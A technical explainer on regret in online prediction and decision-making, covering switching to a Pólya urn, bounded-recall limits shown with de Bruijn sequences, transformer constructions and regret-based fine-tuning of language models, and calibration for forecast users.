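A permanent switch can greatly reduce accuracy if the disruption is temporary. Suppose a model has learned a source in which each bit differs from the previous one 90% of the time. An opponent sends 118 ones in a row, which triggers the switch, and then the original source returns for the remaining 906 rounds. The original model would give about 815 correct guesses in those rounds, but the urn gives only about 453, a loss that external regret doesn't measure.

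A decision maker who needs a low-regret rule, but not a low-regret predictor, can do better in a short game by running Hedge over three options: guess 0, guess 1, or follow the model player. Over 1,024 rounds, the expected payoff is at most 0.023 per round below that of any of the three, including the model player. Regret is therefore at most 0.023, compared with 0.40 for Algorithm 1. A temporary disruption also does less damage, because Hedge can return to the model.

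Hedge can lose up to 24 points even when the model is perfect, whereas Algorithm 1 loses nothing on at least 99.8% of sequences. Hedge still seems the better choice in a game of this length, unless even that loss is unacceptable or the output has to be a forecast.

### Learning with a fixed window

Algorithm 1 replays the game from the first round, which many predictors can't do. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can base its forecast only on the recent states that fit in its *context window*. Mohri and colleagues call a model *L-bounded* if its forecast is a fixed function of the last $L$ states. After the first $L$ rounds, such a model's forecast also can't depend on the round number.

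Game theorists say a rule has *bounded recall* if it uses only the last $L$ rounds. Schneider and Vodrahalli (2024) study such rules in *Online Learning with Bounded Recall*, motivated partly by sequence models with fixed context windows. They prove that with $K$ actions, no such rule can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{\ln K/L}$ per round, however long the game lasts. An opponent can give one action an advantage of about $1/\sqrt L$ per round, which is too small to detect reliably from $L$ rounds.

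Restarting Hedge every $L$ rounds is a simple way to reach this limit. Each block has low regret against every fixed action, so the whole game does too. For a window of 1,000 bits, regret is at most 0.019 per round. But the restarts depend on the round number, and performance drops after each one, even if the opponent's behavior never changes.

Running Hedge, or counting states for the urn, over just the last $L$ rounds doesn't work. Suppose the window is 1,000 bits and an opponent repeats a cycle of 1,000 ones followed by 550 zeros. When the zeros begin, the window is full of ones, so the urn player keeps guessing 1 for about 500 rounds.

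When the 1s return, the window contains 450 old 1s followed by 550 0s. The old 1s drop out first, so for the next 450 rounds each new 1 replaces an old 1. The counts don't change, and the urn player keeps guessing 0.

At a temperature of $1/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, the urn player scores about 567 in each cycle of 1,550 rounds. Always guessing 1 scores 1,000, so regret is about 0.28 per round for as long as the opponent repeats the cycle.

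Schneider and Vodrahalli prove a general version of this result for every rule that nearly always plays the action with a clear lead in the window, a class that includes Hedge. For each such rule, there is a sequence on which regret approaches at least 1/18 per round. *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) applies the result to Hedge with a window one tenth as long as the game, where no learning rate gives low regret. Schneider and Vodrahalli also show that a rule can't have low regret if it is a fixed function of the window and ignores the order of the rounds in it.

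Their solution is to average over restarts. In each round, the rule computes what Hedge would do if it had started at each possible point in the window, then averages the results. Recent rounds have the most influence because runs from nearly every starting point include them.

This works because the answers that share a starting point make up one ordinary run of Hedge over $L$ rounds, with each answer weighted by $1/L$. Every run has low regret against any fixed action, so the average does too. Regret is at most $1+L/T$ times the bound for a single run, counting the incomplete runs at both ends of the game.

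In the cycle of 1,000 1s and 550 0s, this rule scores about 1,035, slightly more than always guessing 1.

Forgetting old rounds can even help when conditions change. In Schneider and Vodrahalli's simulations of 1,000 rounds, the payoff of one action rose and fell periodically, and the rules with a window of 150 rounds had lower regret than a method related to Hedge that used the whole history. On a sequence designed to defeat simple windowed rules, that Hedge-related method had large positive regret when limited to the window, while both restart rules had clearly negative regret.

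### Two sources that look the same through the window

Mohri and colleagues note that some L-bounded predictors, which use a fixed window, achieve low regret. But Theorem 4.1 shows that it isn't always possible to make a given L-bounded model low-regret while keeping its forecasts nearly the same and its window the same length.

Their proof uses a *de Bruijn sequence*, a cyclic sequence that contains every string of a given length exactly once. For strings of three bits, one example is

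$$0\ 0\ 0\ 1\ 0\ 1\ 1\ 1$$

The sequence contains each of the eight three-bit strings once when read in a circle, so each string is always followed by the same bit. For example, 000 is followed by 1, and 001 by 0.

Now define two sources, each of which starts with three fair coin flips. After that, source A looks at the last three bits and produces the bit that follows them in the de Bruijn sequence. Source B produces the opposite bit. In a game of six rounds, the sources behave as follows:

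| First three bits | Next three from source A | Next three from source B |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 000 |
| 001 | 011 | 101 |
| 010 | 111 | 011 |
| 011 | 100 | 010 |
| 100 | 010 | 110 |
| 101 | 110 | 001 |
| 110 | 001 | 100 |
| 111 | 000 | 111 |

All eight strings appear exactly once in each column. The same is true of the windows in between, such as the second to fourth bits, so each window has a probability of 1/8 in every round under both sources. Three recent bits therefore give no information about which source produced them. But after any given window, the two sources produce different next bits.

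Suppose a model with a three-bit window has learned source A perfectly, but the bits come from source B. After the opening, every forecast is wrong. A person who remembered the whole game would notice the first mistake. The model cannot, because checking an earlier forecast requires four bits, the three it was based on and the one that followed, and its window holds only three.

A longer window doesn't solve the problem if the source uses all of it. For any $L$, there is a de Bruijn sequence that contains every string of $L$ bits once, and the same construction works.

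In *Exponential Weights Algorithms for Selective Learning*, Qiao and Valiant (2021) use a similar idea against a learner who chooses a model by its recent record. They mix in bad models whose recent records can look like those of good ones.

### Where 1/24 comes from

Theorem 4.1 quantifies the tradeoff for a game twice as long as the window. If the original model is a perfect copy of source A, then any other L-bounded model has either a TV distance of at least 1/24 from the original or regret of at least 1/24 on some sequence.

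Let $M$ be the candidate replacement. Call a window *committed* if $M$ gives source A's next bit a probability of at least 2/3, and let $\rho$ be the share of windows that are committed.

First, suppose the bits come from source B. In the first half, the bits are fair coin flips, so the decision maker earns one half per round on average. In the second half, every window is equally likely. In a committed window, the quantal best response guesses source A's bit at least two thirds of the time, so the expected payoff is at most 1/3. (This requires a window of at least five bits, because the temperature of $1/\sqrt L$ is too high in shorter windows.) In the other windows, the payoff is at most 1.

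As always in the guessing game, the best fixed guess earns at least one half per round, so expected regret is at least

$$\frac12\left(\frac12-\frac{\rho}{3}-(1-\rho)\right)=\frac{\rho}{3}-\frac14$$

The factor of one half appears because only the second half of the game counts.

Next, we compare the distribution of $M$ with that of the original model, using just the first $L+1$ bits. The original model never produces source B's bit after the opening. In each window that isn't committed, $M$ produces it with probability greater than 1/3. Those windows are a share $1-\rho$ of the total, so the TV distance is at least $(1-\rho)/3$. Changing how often $M$ produces each opening can't reduce the distance below this.

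Adding the two lower bounds eliminates $\rho$:

$$\left(\frac{\rho}{3}-\frac14\right)+\frac{1-\rho}{3}=\frac1{12}$$

The TV distance and the expected regret add up to at least 1/12, so at least one of them must be 1/24 or more. If the expected regret on source B is at least 1/24, then the regret on some sequence must also be at least 1/24.

The problem is worse for long windows than the constant indicates. With a window of 1,000 bits, the quantal best response turns a forecast of 2/3 into an almost certain guess, so the payoff in a committed window is close to 0 instead of 1/3. The lower bound on regret becomes $\rho/2-1/4$. A model within a TV distance of 1/24 of the original must have $\rho\ge7/8$, so its regret is at least about 0.19.

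The example doesn't require a huge table of forecasts, because a short rule can generate them. With a three-bit window, source A's next bit is 1 exactly when the first two bits in the window differ, except after 000 and 100, and similar short rules exist for longer windows. But the forecast is unusual in that flipping the oldest bit in the window always flips it. Most real sources depend less on the distant past, and the theorem doesn't show that their models are impossible to fix.

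The constant model, for example, is easy to fix. Its forecast doesn't depend on past bits, so we can check every forecast whose outcome is still in the window.

### Adding spare context

Theorem 4.2 shows how much a longer window helps. The original model still uses $L$ states for each forecast, but the new one can use $L'=L+\Delta$ states. The extra $\Delta$ states let it check recent forecasts.

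Algorithm 2 combines Algorithm 1 with the averaged restarts of Schneider and Vodrahalli. For each possible starting point in the last $\Delta$ rounds, it runs a copy of Algorithm 1 that counts payoffs only from that point. The older states give the original model the context it needs for its first forecasts. The algorithm averages the quantal best responses for all the copies and outputs the forecast that would produce this average. Mohri and colleagues restrict the method to two actions, where such a forecast always exists.

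Adding context solves the problem in the de Bruijn example. With source B, every forecast from the original model that the algorithm can check is wrong. Once a copy has enough failed forecasts to pass its threshold, it switches to the urn. As old failures drop out of the window, new ones replace them.

On ordinary data, none of the copies switches, so the output is the original forecast. But a single false switch can change the forecast a lot. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, the original model gives 1 a probability of 90%, and one copy has switched to the urn and gives 0 a probability of almost 100%. The averaged response guesses 1 with a probability of 99.9%. At the temperature of $1/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, the forecast that produces this response is only 61%.

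The proof therefore has to ensure that no copy ever switches. A game of $T$ rounds has up to $\Delta T$ stretches that could cause a false switch, each with a different combination of starting point and length. If each stretch has at most a $1/(T\Delta^{\alpha+1})$ chance of causing one, the total chance is at most $\Delta^{-\alpha}$, which is the theorem's bound on TV distance.

Algorithm 2 as printed doesn't quite achieve this, because it runs Algorithm 1 with a game length of $\Delta$, and the resulting threshold doesn't account for $T$. The threshold has to be higher, with a main term after $\Delta$ rounds of

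$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln T+8(\alpha+1)\ln\Delta}{\Delta}}$$

Mohri and colleagues use this expression in their regret bound. They add a smaller term of order $1/\Delta$, but it should be of order $1/\sqrt\Delta$, up to logarithms, to cover the urn's own regret and the regret added by quantal responses. The correction doesn't change the conclusion that regret falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt\Delta$.

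The spare context has to be large. In a game of 10 million rounds with $\alpha=1$, the main term is 0.49 with 1,000 spare states, 0.17 with 10,000 and 0.056 with 100,000. The length of the game matters much less, since it appears only inside a logarithm.

### Models with long windows

The limits of bounded recall matter only when the game is longer than the context window. If the whole game fits, the model can use the full history and Algorithm 1 applies. For example, a window of a million states is as good as unlimited memory for a game of 100,000 rounds.

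A language model's window is measured in tokens, though, and a single round can take many. If an inventory planner gives a model a 500-token summary of each day's orders and deliveries, a window of a million tokens holds 2,000 days. If half of that window is spare and the planner uses the model for 10,000 days, the main term in the regret bound is 0.43. For payoffs between 0 and 1, this is halved to 0.21, which is still too high to offer much protection. A numerical predictor that uses one token per round would have far more spare context in a window of the same size.

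A developer could create spare context by limiting how much of the window the original model uses. If the window holds a million states, the model could base its forecasts on 900,000 of them and leave 100,000 for checking. Over 10 million rounds of the guessing game, that would limit regret to about 0.065, including the smaller terms.

Shortening the original model's context may make its forecasts worse. Theorem 4.2 doesn't include this loss, because it measures the distance from the model with the shortened context. The loss may be small if the oldest states rarely affect the forecast, though the TV distance over a long sequence could still be large.

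Computing time is another obstacle. With 100,000 spare states, Algorithm 2 must consider 100,000 starting points for every forecast. Schneider and Vodrahalli acknowledge that their averaged rule takes more computation than ordinary methods. They also describe a version that picks one starting point at random in each round. This version has the same expected payoff and runs only one copy at a time.

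It may be simpler to store the necessary information outside the window. To run Algorithm 1 in the guessing game, a program only has to remember the number of 1s and 0s so far, the urn player's total lead, and whether a switch has happened. It can update these after each round without replaying the history. This small record is enough in the de Bruijn example, where even a window half as long as the game is too short.

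Low regret is possible with very little memory, even with bandit feedback. *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model* (2026) gives a method for this case whose total regret is of order $nT^{2/3}$ for $n$ actions, up to logarithmic factors, and whose memory grows only as a power of $\log(nT)$.

Theorem 4.1 therefore limits a predictor that depends only on its window, but not a larger system that keeps its own records. A trading firm, for example, already records its profits and losses, and could add a running estimate of what the urn player would have earned on the same days.

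## Can low regret be trained into a transformer or a language model?

Algorithm 1 is a program outside the predictor that switches to the Pólya urn when the predictor does too badly. A developer may prefer a single network that makes the switch itself. This requires that weights implementing the algorithm exist and that training finds them. Mohri and colleagues prove that such weights exist for transformers, then test training in a small experiment.

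### What four more layers can compute

A transformer processes a sequence in layers. In each layer, attention heads give every position a weighted average of values from that position and earlier ones. The network scores each of these positions, and a position's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score.

Theorem 5.1 starts from a transformer with $L$ layers that computes the original model's forecasts exactly. It shows that a transformer with $L+4$ layers can approximate Algorithm 1. The urn's forecast is the easy part. If all past positions have the same score, a head that averages a value of 1 for each past 1 and 0 for each past 0 returns the share of 1s so far. A special token at the start of the sequence accounts for the urn's starting balls. All this fits into the original model's last layer, and the added layers do the rest:

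- Layer $L+1$ collects each action's expected payoff, under both forecasts, from recent positions.
- Layer $L+2$ turns these payoffs into quantal best responses. Attention weights are already exponentials, so multiplying the payoffs by $\sqrt T$ gives the response at temperature $1/\sqrt T$.
- Layer $L+3$ averages what the model player and the urn player have earned, and compares the urn player's lead with the threshold.
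- Layer $L+4$ checks whether the lead has ever reached the threshold. A round in which it did gets a score of $2T$, the starting token gets $T$, and other rounds get 0. After taking exponentials, one such round outweighs everything else, so the switch is permanent.

The copy differs from the original in two ways, neither of which matters much in a long game. It takes $K$ rounds to detect a breach of the threshold, where $K$ is the number of actions, and it may or may not register a breach when the lead is extremely close to the threshold.

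In Mohri and colleagues' construction, the number of heads grows with $K^2$ and the width of the network with $K^3$, where $K$ is the number of actions. They describe the increase in size as mild, which is true when there are few actions, but for an inventory planner with 100 possible order sizes, $K^3$ is a million. The weights also depend on the length of the game, and the whole game has to fit in the context window.

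The theorem does not establish whether training would find these weights. Some of the scores are huge, such as $2T=2{,}048$ in a game of 1,024 rounds, and the proof gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce them.

### Teaching a small network to switch

Algorithm 1 almost never makes the switch on ordinary training data, so such data are poor for teaching it. Mohri and colleagues therefore add sequences on which the original model does badly.

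They used NanoDO, a minimal transformer, with three layers, four attention heads, an embedding dimension of 256 and a context of 1,024 bits. The construction adds more than three layers, so if this network learns to switch, it must do so in another way. They trained three versions, each for 500 steps with 128 sequences per step.

The original model learned from sequences in which a coin lands on 1 a third of the time for the first 512 bits and two thirds of the time for the last 512. The urn model learned from sequences generated by the Pólya urn. Generating a sequence this way is equivalent to picking a coin at random, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, and flipping it 1,024 times. (The paper's formula for these sequences leaves out the starting balls. Without them every bit would repeat the first, so the real data presumably included them.)

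To train the robust model, they combined sequences from the changing coin with an equal number of urn sequences, keeping an urn sequence only if the original model's regret on it rose above $1.5/\sqrt t$ after some round $t$. They masked the training loss up to that round, so the network learned only from what came afterward. Without the mask, it would have learned to predict the openings of urn sequences, and its forecasts on ordinary openings would have changed too.

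### Regret on eight sources

Mohri and colleagues then measured regret on 128 sequences from each of eight sources. The last column below gives the calculated regret the original model would have if it had learned its own source perfectly.

| Test source | Chance of a 1 | Regret of a perfect original model |
|---|---|---|
| Training source | 1/3, then 2/3 | −0.155 |
| Reversed | 2/3, then 1/3 | 0.18 |
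| Constant, low | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| Constant, high | 2/3 | 0.17 |
| Four periodic sources | Rises and falls 2, 5, 10 or 20 times | 0.14 to 0.18 |

On the training source, a perfect forecaster guesses two thirds of the bits correctly, while a guess fixed in advance is right half the time. The forecaster's expected regret against that guess is $1/2-2/3=-1/6$, or about −0.167. The best fixed guess in hindsight scores about 0.012 above one half by luck, so expected regret against it is about −0.155. The original and robust networks both had a measured regret of around −0.16, so the extra training did little or no harm here. An exact urn player would have had regret near zero, because it keeps guessing 0 for almost the whole second half.

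The robust and urn models had vanishing regret on the other seven sources. Mohri and colleagues conclude that the robust model learned Algorithm 1's switching policy. But the threshold in the experiment falls to about 0.05 by the end of the game, compared with 0.35 for the theorem's Algorithm 1 with $\alpha=1$. On the reversed and constant coins, the urn player's lead over a perfect original model is typically at most 0.33 halfway through and 0.17 at the end. Algorithm 1 would almost never have switched for these sources, so the experiment's success there depends on a threshold that the theorem doesn't cover.

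The tighter threshold causes more false alarms. If a sequence from the training source opens with three 1s, which happens in one sequence in 27, the original model's regret is 1, above the threshold of 0.87. About 5% of sequences from this source reach the threshold at some point, whereas Algorithm 1's rate of false switches is at most 0.2% by Theorem 3.1.

These alarms do less harm than a permanent switch would, because the network doesn't learn a permanent switch from its training data. In training, the network saw both ordinary sequences and urn sequences that opened with three 1s, so the best forecast after that opening is a blend of the two sources' forecasts, weighted by how likely each source was to produce the history. Here the urn gets 87% of the weight, and the forecast for another 1 is 74%, between the original model's 33% and the urn's 80%. If the next bits look ordinary, the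 weight moves back toward the original model. After 100 bits with 35 ones, the blended forecast is again within half a percentage point of 1/3.

A network that learned this blend would recover from a temporary disruption, which Algorithm 1 can't do. But the proof of low regret for Algorithm 1 relies on a permanent switch, so it doesn't apply to the blend.

### Distance between the networks

Mohri and colleagues also compared the networks' forecasts. They trained the original model twice with different random seeds, which shows how much two networks differ by chance alone.

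| Networks compared | TV distance over the whole sequence | Average TV distance per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Original, seed 1 and seed 2 | 0.42 | 0.016 |
| Robust and original, seed 1 | 0.76 | 0.020 |
| Robust and original, seed 2 | 0.69 | 0.030 |
| Urn and original, seed 1 | 1.00 | 0.153 |
| Urn and original, seed 2 | 1.00 | 0.166 |

Tiny differences between two copies of the same model are enough to produce a distance as large as 0.42. For example, if one forecaster always gives 1 a probability of 33.3% and another always gives it 34.9%, the TV distance between them over 1,024 bits is about 0.40. Yet both lead the decision maker to guess 0 almost every time.

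The distance per forecast is therefore a better guide to whether decisions will change. By this measure, the robust model is about one to two times as far from the original as a second copy is, and the urn model is five to eight times as far from the original as the robust model is. The distances measured over whole sequences can't confirm the theorem's bound of 0.002, because differences between random seeds are 200 times larger than that bound.

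Both measures average over sequences from the training source, so they give almost no information about a model's forecasts after an adversary has chosen the start of a sequence.

### An opponent the experiment left out

Every test source sets the probability of each bit in advance, so none reacts to the network's guesses. Mohri and colleagues didn't train an attacker.

This omission matters because small forecast errors can have a large effect at a low temperature. Over 1,024 rounds the temperature is 1/32, so a forecast of 52/48 gives the decision maker a 78% chance of guessing the more likely bit. Suppose the network has learned the urn's rule with an error of only 0.02 per forecast, but the error favors 1 after some histories and 0 after others. An opponent with a copy of the network could exploit these errors, which the exact urn does not have, by sending the less likely bit every time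 and keeping the forecast close to 50/50. The decision maker would then score about 0.22 per round, with regret of at least 0.28 per round.

It is unknown whether the trained network has errors of this kind, but a first test would take little compute. In each of 1,024 rounds, the tester would send the network whichever bit it had assigned the lower probability.

### Using regret as the training loss

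Park and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had growing regret in some simple cases, propose training a model to minimize regret directly. The model sees the loss of every action in past rounds and outputs its next choice, so it is a decision rule and makes no forecast. Ideally, training would minimize the regret on the worst possible sequence of losses. Finding that sequence is usually infeasible, so they sample $N$ sequences at a time and minimize

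$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}h(R_j)\,f(R_j,k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(R_j,k)}\right]$$

where $R_j$ is the total regret on sequence $j$. The function $h$ could be the square, and $f$ gives more weight to sequences with high regret, for example $f(R,k)=e^{kR}$. Leaving $h$ aside, suppose that three sequences have regrets of 1, 2 and 4. Their plain average is 2.33. With $k=1$ the weighted average is 3.65, and with $k=5$ it is almost exactly 4. A large $k$ therefore makes the loss close to the highest regret in the sample.

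This *regret-loss* doesn't require labels for the right actions. Park and colleagues prove that as $N$ and $k$ grow without limit, a model that minimizes the loss has worst-case regret close to the lowest that its architecture allows. The remaining gap shrinks as the training set grows. In the limit, this guarantee covers every opponent whose losses stay within the assumed range. A finite sample may not include the worst sequence, since even a guessing game of 25 rounds has about 34 million possible sequences.

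Their other main result requires only one sampled sequence at a time, but it applies to a very simple network, a single attention layer without the usual exponential weights. They prove that the parameters with the lowest expected squared regret make the network equivalent to *follow-the-regularized-leader* (FTRL), once its output is projected onto the allowed set of choices. FTRL picks the choice that would have done best so far, with a penalty for distance from a neutral starting point. The theorem gives a version with a squared-distance penalty, whereas Hedge uses an entropy penalty.

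Random sequences can teach protection against an opponent. The training losses are independent and symmetric around zero, so every rule has the same average loss and the same average regret. Squaring the regret gives high values more weight. Regret tends to be high when the losses happen to favor one action throughout, because always choosing that action then does very well. A rule that leans toward the leading action has lower regret on those sequences and slightly worse results on others.

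FTRL has low regret against every opponent with bounded losses, so this network does too, even though it was trained only on random sequences. But the result applies to the exact optimum of a one-layer network and doesn't extend to a full language model.

Park and colleagues trained single-layer and larger transformers. On random losses, the transformers' regret was comparable to that of FTRL and GPT-4. After training on losses that followed a linear trend, both kinds of transformer had lower regret on such losses than FTRL and GPT-4. They also had low regret in two cases where GPT-4 had failed. But GPT-4 did better in repeated games with two to four players. Park and colleagues suggest that FTRL may not be the best algorithm for such games, which can be less adversarial, and that training may not have found the true optimum.

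### Training against swap regret

The projection in that theorem happens only after training. In *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, Park and Ozdaglar (2026) include the final step in the training loss and have the network output probabilities over actions. They find weights at which the network computes Hedge exactly, with a learning rate of order $1/\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that these weights are a stationary point of the regret-loss when the training losses are independent Gaussian noise.

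A network with these weights would have low regret against all opponents, and training would stop if it reached them, because the gradient is zero at a stationary point. But training may never reach them, and a stationary point need not be a minimum, so this result is weaker than the earlier theorem.

Park and Ozdaglar also introduce a *swap-regret loss*, which replaces external regret with swap regret. At the loss's stationary point, the network reproduces Blum and Mansour's conversion, with one attention head for each action. Each head runs its own copy of Hedge and recommends what to play instead of its action. The network then finds probabilities that stay the same when every head's recommendation is applied.

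For example, suppose the head for 0 assigns probability 0.2 to switching to 1, and the head for 1 assigns probability 0.6 to switching to 0. Playing 0 with probability 0.75 and 1 with probability 0.25 balances the switches in each direction, since $0.75\times0.2=0.25\times0.6$. Applying the heads' swaps would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the network's expected reward is the same with or without them. Because each head has low regret, no other set of swaps could have gained much. As with the external version, this guarantee covers all opponents only if training reaches the stationary point.

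### Fine-tuning on low-regret games

Language models write out their reasoning and choices in words, which makes it hard to minimize regret by gradient descent. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, instead train a model to imitate its own best games. The model plays the same scenario several times, and the trainer keeps the few games with the lowest regret and trains the model on their full text. The procedure then repeats with the updated model.

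They first tried this on a one-layer network with numerical inputs, which came to behave almost exactly like Hedge. They trained it on 25 rounds and tested it over 100, on kinds of rewards it hadn't seen. Two of these tests show how much the choice of opponent matters. The slopes below appear to be regret per round, on rewards of up to about 10.

| Rule | Random yes-or-no rewards | "Adaptive" rewards |
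|---|---|---|
| Always play the past leader | 0.02 | 6.67 |
| Network before training | 0.80 | 3.33 |
| Network after training | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The results are consistent with an opponent who assigns a reward of 0 to whichever of three actions the player is most likely to choose, and 10 to the other two. Against this opponent, a player who always follows the leader would earn nothing, while the best fixed action would earn about 6.67 per round. The trained network did far better than following the leader here. Following the leader did best on random rewards, so a test on those alone would have favored the most exploitable rule.

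Park and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the procedure leads to FTRL, which has low regret against every opponent. The proof assumes a single layer, unlimited games per scenario and random Gaussian rewards. They have only test results for language models. The table gives total regret with three actions, over 50 rounds for Gemma-2-9b-it and 25 for GPT-4o mini. Both models had trained on shorter games with the same kinds of rewards.

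| Model and rewards | Average before | Average after | Highest before | Highest after | Highest for FTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Gaussian | 20.6 | 20.5 | 137.2 | 93.1 | 49.7 |
| Gemma, uniform | 28.5 | 12.1 | 227.5 | 122.5 | 55.0 |
| Gemma, sine trend | 18.0 | 13.3 | 186.8 | 139.8 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gaussian | 27.4 | 25.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, uniform | 22.3 | 17.1 | 70.8 | 39.7 | 39.2 |
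| GPT-4o mini, sine trend | 11.2 | 9.8 | 40.6 | 39.6 | 38.1 |

Training lowered every regret figure, and the trained models often had lower average regret than FTRL. But the highest regret matters more for protection against an opponent, and Gemma's was still about two to two and a half times FTRL's. GPT-4o mini's was much closer to FTRL's. These are the highest values among random sequences, and an opponent who looked for bad sequences could probably find some that cause higher regret.

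The evidence is weaker with bandit feedback, where the model receives only the payoff of the action it chose. For Gemma and Qwen3-8B, on a kind of reward they hadn't trained on, comparing final regret before and after training gave a p-value of 0.28, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

In these training scenarios, selecting games by regret was also equivalent to selecting them by reward, because the rewards didn't depend on the model's choices. When the rewards in a scenario are the same each time, the best fixed action earns the same total in every game, so the game with the lowest regret is the one with the highest reward. The two criteria can differ only if the opponent reacts to the model's choices.

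### Fine-tuning on rewards or optimal play

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) train models explicitly on rewards, using reinforcement learning on reasoning the models generate themselves. The training increased exploration in bandit problems and tic-tac-toe, and narrowed what they call the knowing-doing gap, a model's failure to act on what it knows. That gap resembles the one Sobotka and colleagues found between models' beliefs and their choices. Closing it would make a model better at using a good forecast, but could also make its choices easier to predict. Better results on these tasks don't establish a regret bound that holds against every opponent.

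Another approach is to fine-tune a language model on games played by an optimal policy, as Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) do in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*. At test time, the model reads a few examples from a new task and then acts. In long tasks where the model could see the full state, this approach roughly halved the gap between its reward and the best possible reward.

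The theory covers a single attention layer and bounds the average shortfall on new tasks from the training distribution. The bound also assumes that prediction errors stay small in the situations the model's own actions lead to. An opponent could deliberately create situations where those errors are large.

In some of their tasks, the optimal policy considers a list of plausible models of the world and can plan for the least favorable one. A language model that imitates this policy well could inherit some of its caution, but only for the models on the list. A rival trader who behaves unlike any of them could still exploit the language model.

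## Can one forecast protect decision makers with different goals?

Algorithm 1 decides when to abandon a trained model by calculating what the decision maker would have earned, so it needs their payoffs. A firm that runs its own predictor can supply them. But a public forecast, such as a weather report, has many users who want different things from it, and the forecaster usually doesn't know their payoffs.

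### A forecast that helps one user and hurts another

Suppose frost comes on 500 of 1,000 nights. Each evening, a forecaster announces that the chance of frost is either 100% or 0%. The forecaster is right on 80% of the frosty nights and 80% of the others.

One user scores a point for each night they correctly guess whether there will be frost. Trusting the forecast earns 800 points, while making the same guess every night would earn 500.

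Another user grows fruit. Covering the plants costs 0.1 a night, and a frost on uncovered plants costs 1. A grower who trusts the forecast pays 50 to cover the plants on 500 nights and loses 100 to the 100 unannounced frosts, for a total of 150. Covering the plants every night would have cost 100. Trusting the forecast therefore raised the grower's costs by half, a regret of 0.05 per night.

The example is adapted from *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023), which points out that such a forecaster looks good on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. It scores 0.2 here, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The paper also proves that for any single bounded scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, a forecaster can do as well as the constant forecast on that rule and still cause some user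 high regret.

The grower lost money because the actual chance was 20% when the forecaster said 0%. If the forecaster had said 20% and 80% instead, the grower would have covered the plants every night, and the guesser would still have scored 800.

### What calibration guarantees

A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and so on. Let $n_q$ be the number of rounds with a forecast of $q$, and $m_q$ the number of those rounds in which the state was 1. The calibration error is

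$$\frac1T\sum_q\left|m_q-q\,n_q\right|$$

For the frost forecaster, it is 0.2.

Anyone who best responds to perfectly calibrated forecasts has no swap regret, whatever their payoffs are. In the rounds with a 30% forecast, for example, the state was 1 exactly 30% of the time, so each action would have earned the average payoff that the forecast implied. The best response to the forecast was therefore the best action for those rounds. The same is true for every other forecast, so replacing every use of one action with another would not have raised the user's payoff.

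If the forecasts are slightly off, the loss is small. Suppose the true frequency differs from the forecast by $g$, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The forecast then misestimates each action's average payoff by at most $g$, so switching actions gains at most $2g$. Swap regret is at most twice the calibration error.

Foster and Vohra showed in 1997 that perfect calibration is also necessary, and *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) bases its measure of calibration error on this result. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a version for imperfect forecasts. Their example is a user who must state a probability and whose loss is the squared error. This user repeats the forecast but would have done better by stating the true frequency. The user's swap regret is at least the square of the calibration error.

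A forecast can be calibrated without being informative. If a sequence of bits alternates between 0 and 1, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, even though a forecaster who knew the pattern would predict every bit correctly.

### Why the forecaster has to randomise

No deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against every opponent. An opponent who can work out the next forecast can choose the outcome 0 when the forecast is at least 50% and 1 otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5. Errors at the same forecast value all have the same direction, so they don't cancel, and the calibration error is at least 0.5. Oakes and Dawid published arguments against deterministic forecasters in 1985.

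In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a randomised forecaster can be calibrated in the long run, even against an opponent who knows its method. As in the guessing game, the opponent can know the probability of each forecast but has to choose the state without seeing which forecast is drawn.

The forecaster can use this randomness to balance past errors against each other. Suppose it rounds to the nearest 10%. So far, forecasts of 60% have been followed by three more 1s than predicted, and forecasts of 70% by one fewer. The forecaster now says 60% with probability 1/4 and 70% with probability 3/4. A 1 would tend to increase the error at 60% and reduce the error at 70%, and a 0 would do the opposite. Weighted by the size of the existing errors, these effects nearly cancel whichever bit the opponent sends. The remainder comes from the 10-point gap between the forecasts.

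If every forecast has some error, a suitable pair of neighboring forecasts exists. The state can't be 1 less often than forecast when the forecast is 0%, or more often than forecast when it is 100%, so the error must change sign between two neighboring forecasts.

A public forecast may lose this protection, because an opponent can read it before acting. The restaurant chain could wait for the day's demand forecast and then decide how much fish to buy. A deterministic method can achieve *smooth calibration*, a weaker condition that pools the errors of nearby forecasts, so this condition doesn't depend on hiding the forecast. However, *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) explains that the guarantees of smooth calibration assume users also respond smoothly, so that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in their behavior.

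Calibration error also falls slowly. With Foster and Vohra's method, it falls in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times for Hedge's regret. Later work has improved the rate slightly, but Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no method can guarantee a rate faster than about $T^{-0.472}$, which is still slower than Hedge's $T^{-1/2}$.

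### Settling for low external regret

Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this limit by requiring only a low *U-calibration error*, which is the highest external regret that any user with payoffs between −1 and 1 would have from best responding to the forecasts.

The difference from calibration shows up with a grower who has three options:

| Option | Cost without frost | Cost with frost |
|---|---|---|
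| No cover | 0 | 1 |
| Light cloth | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Heater | 0.3 | 0.3 |

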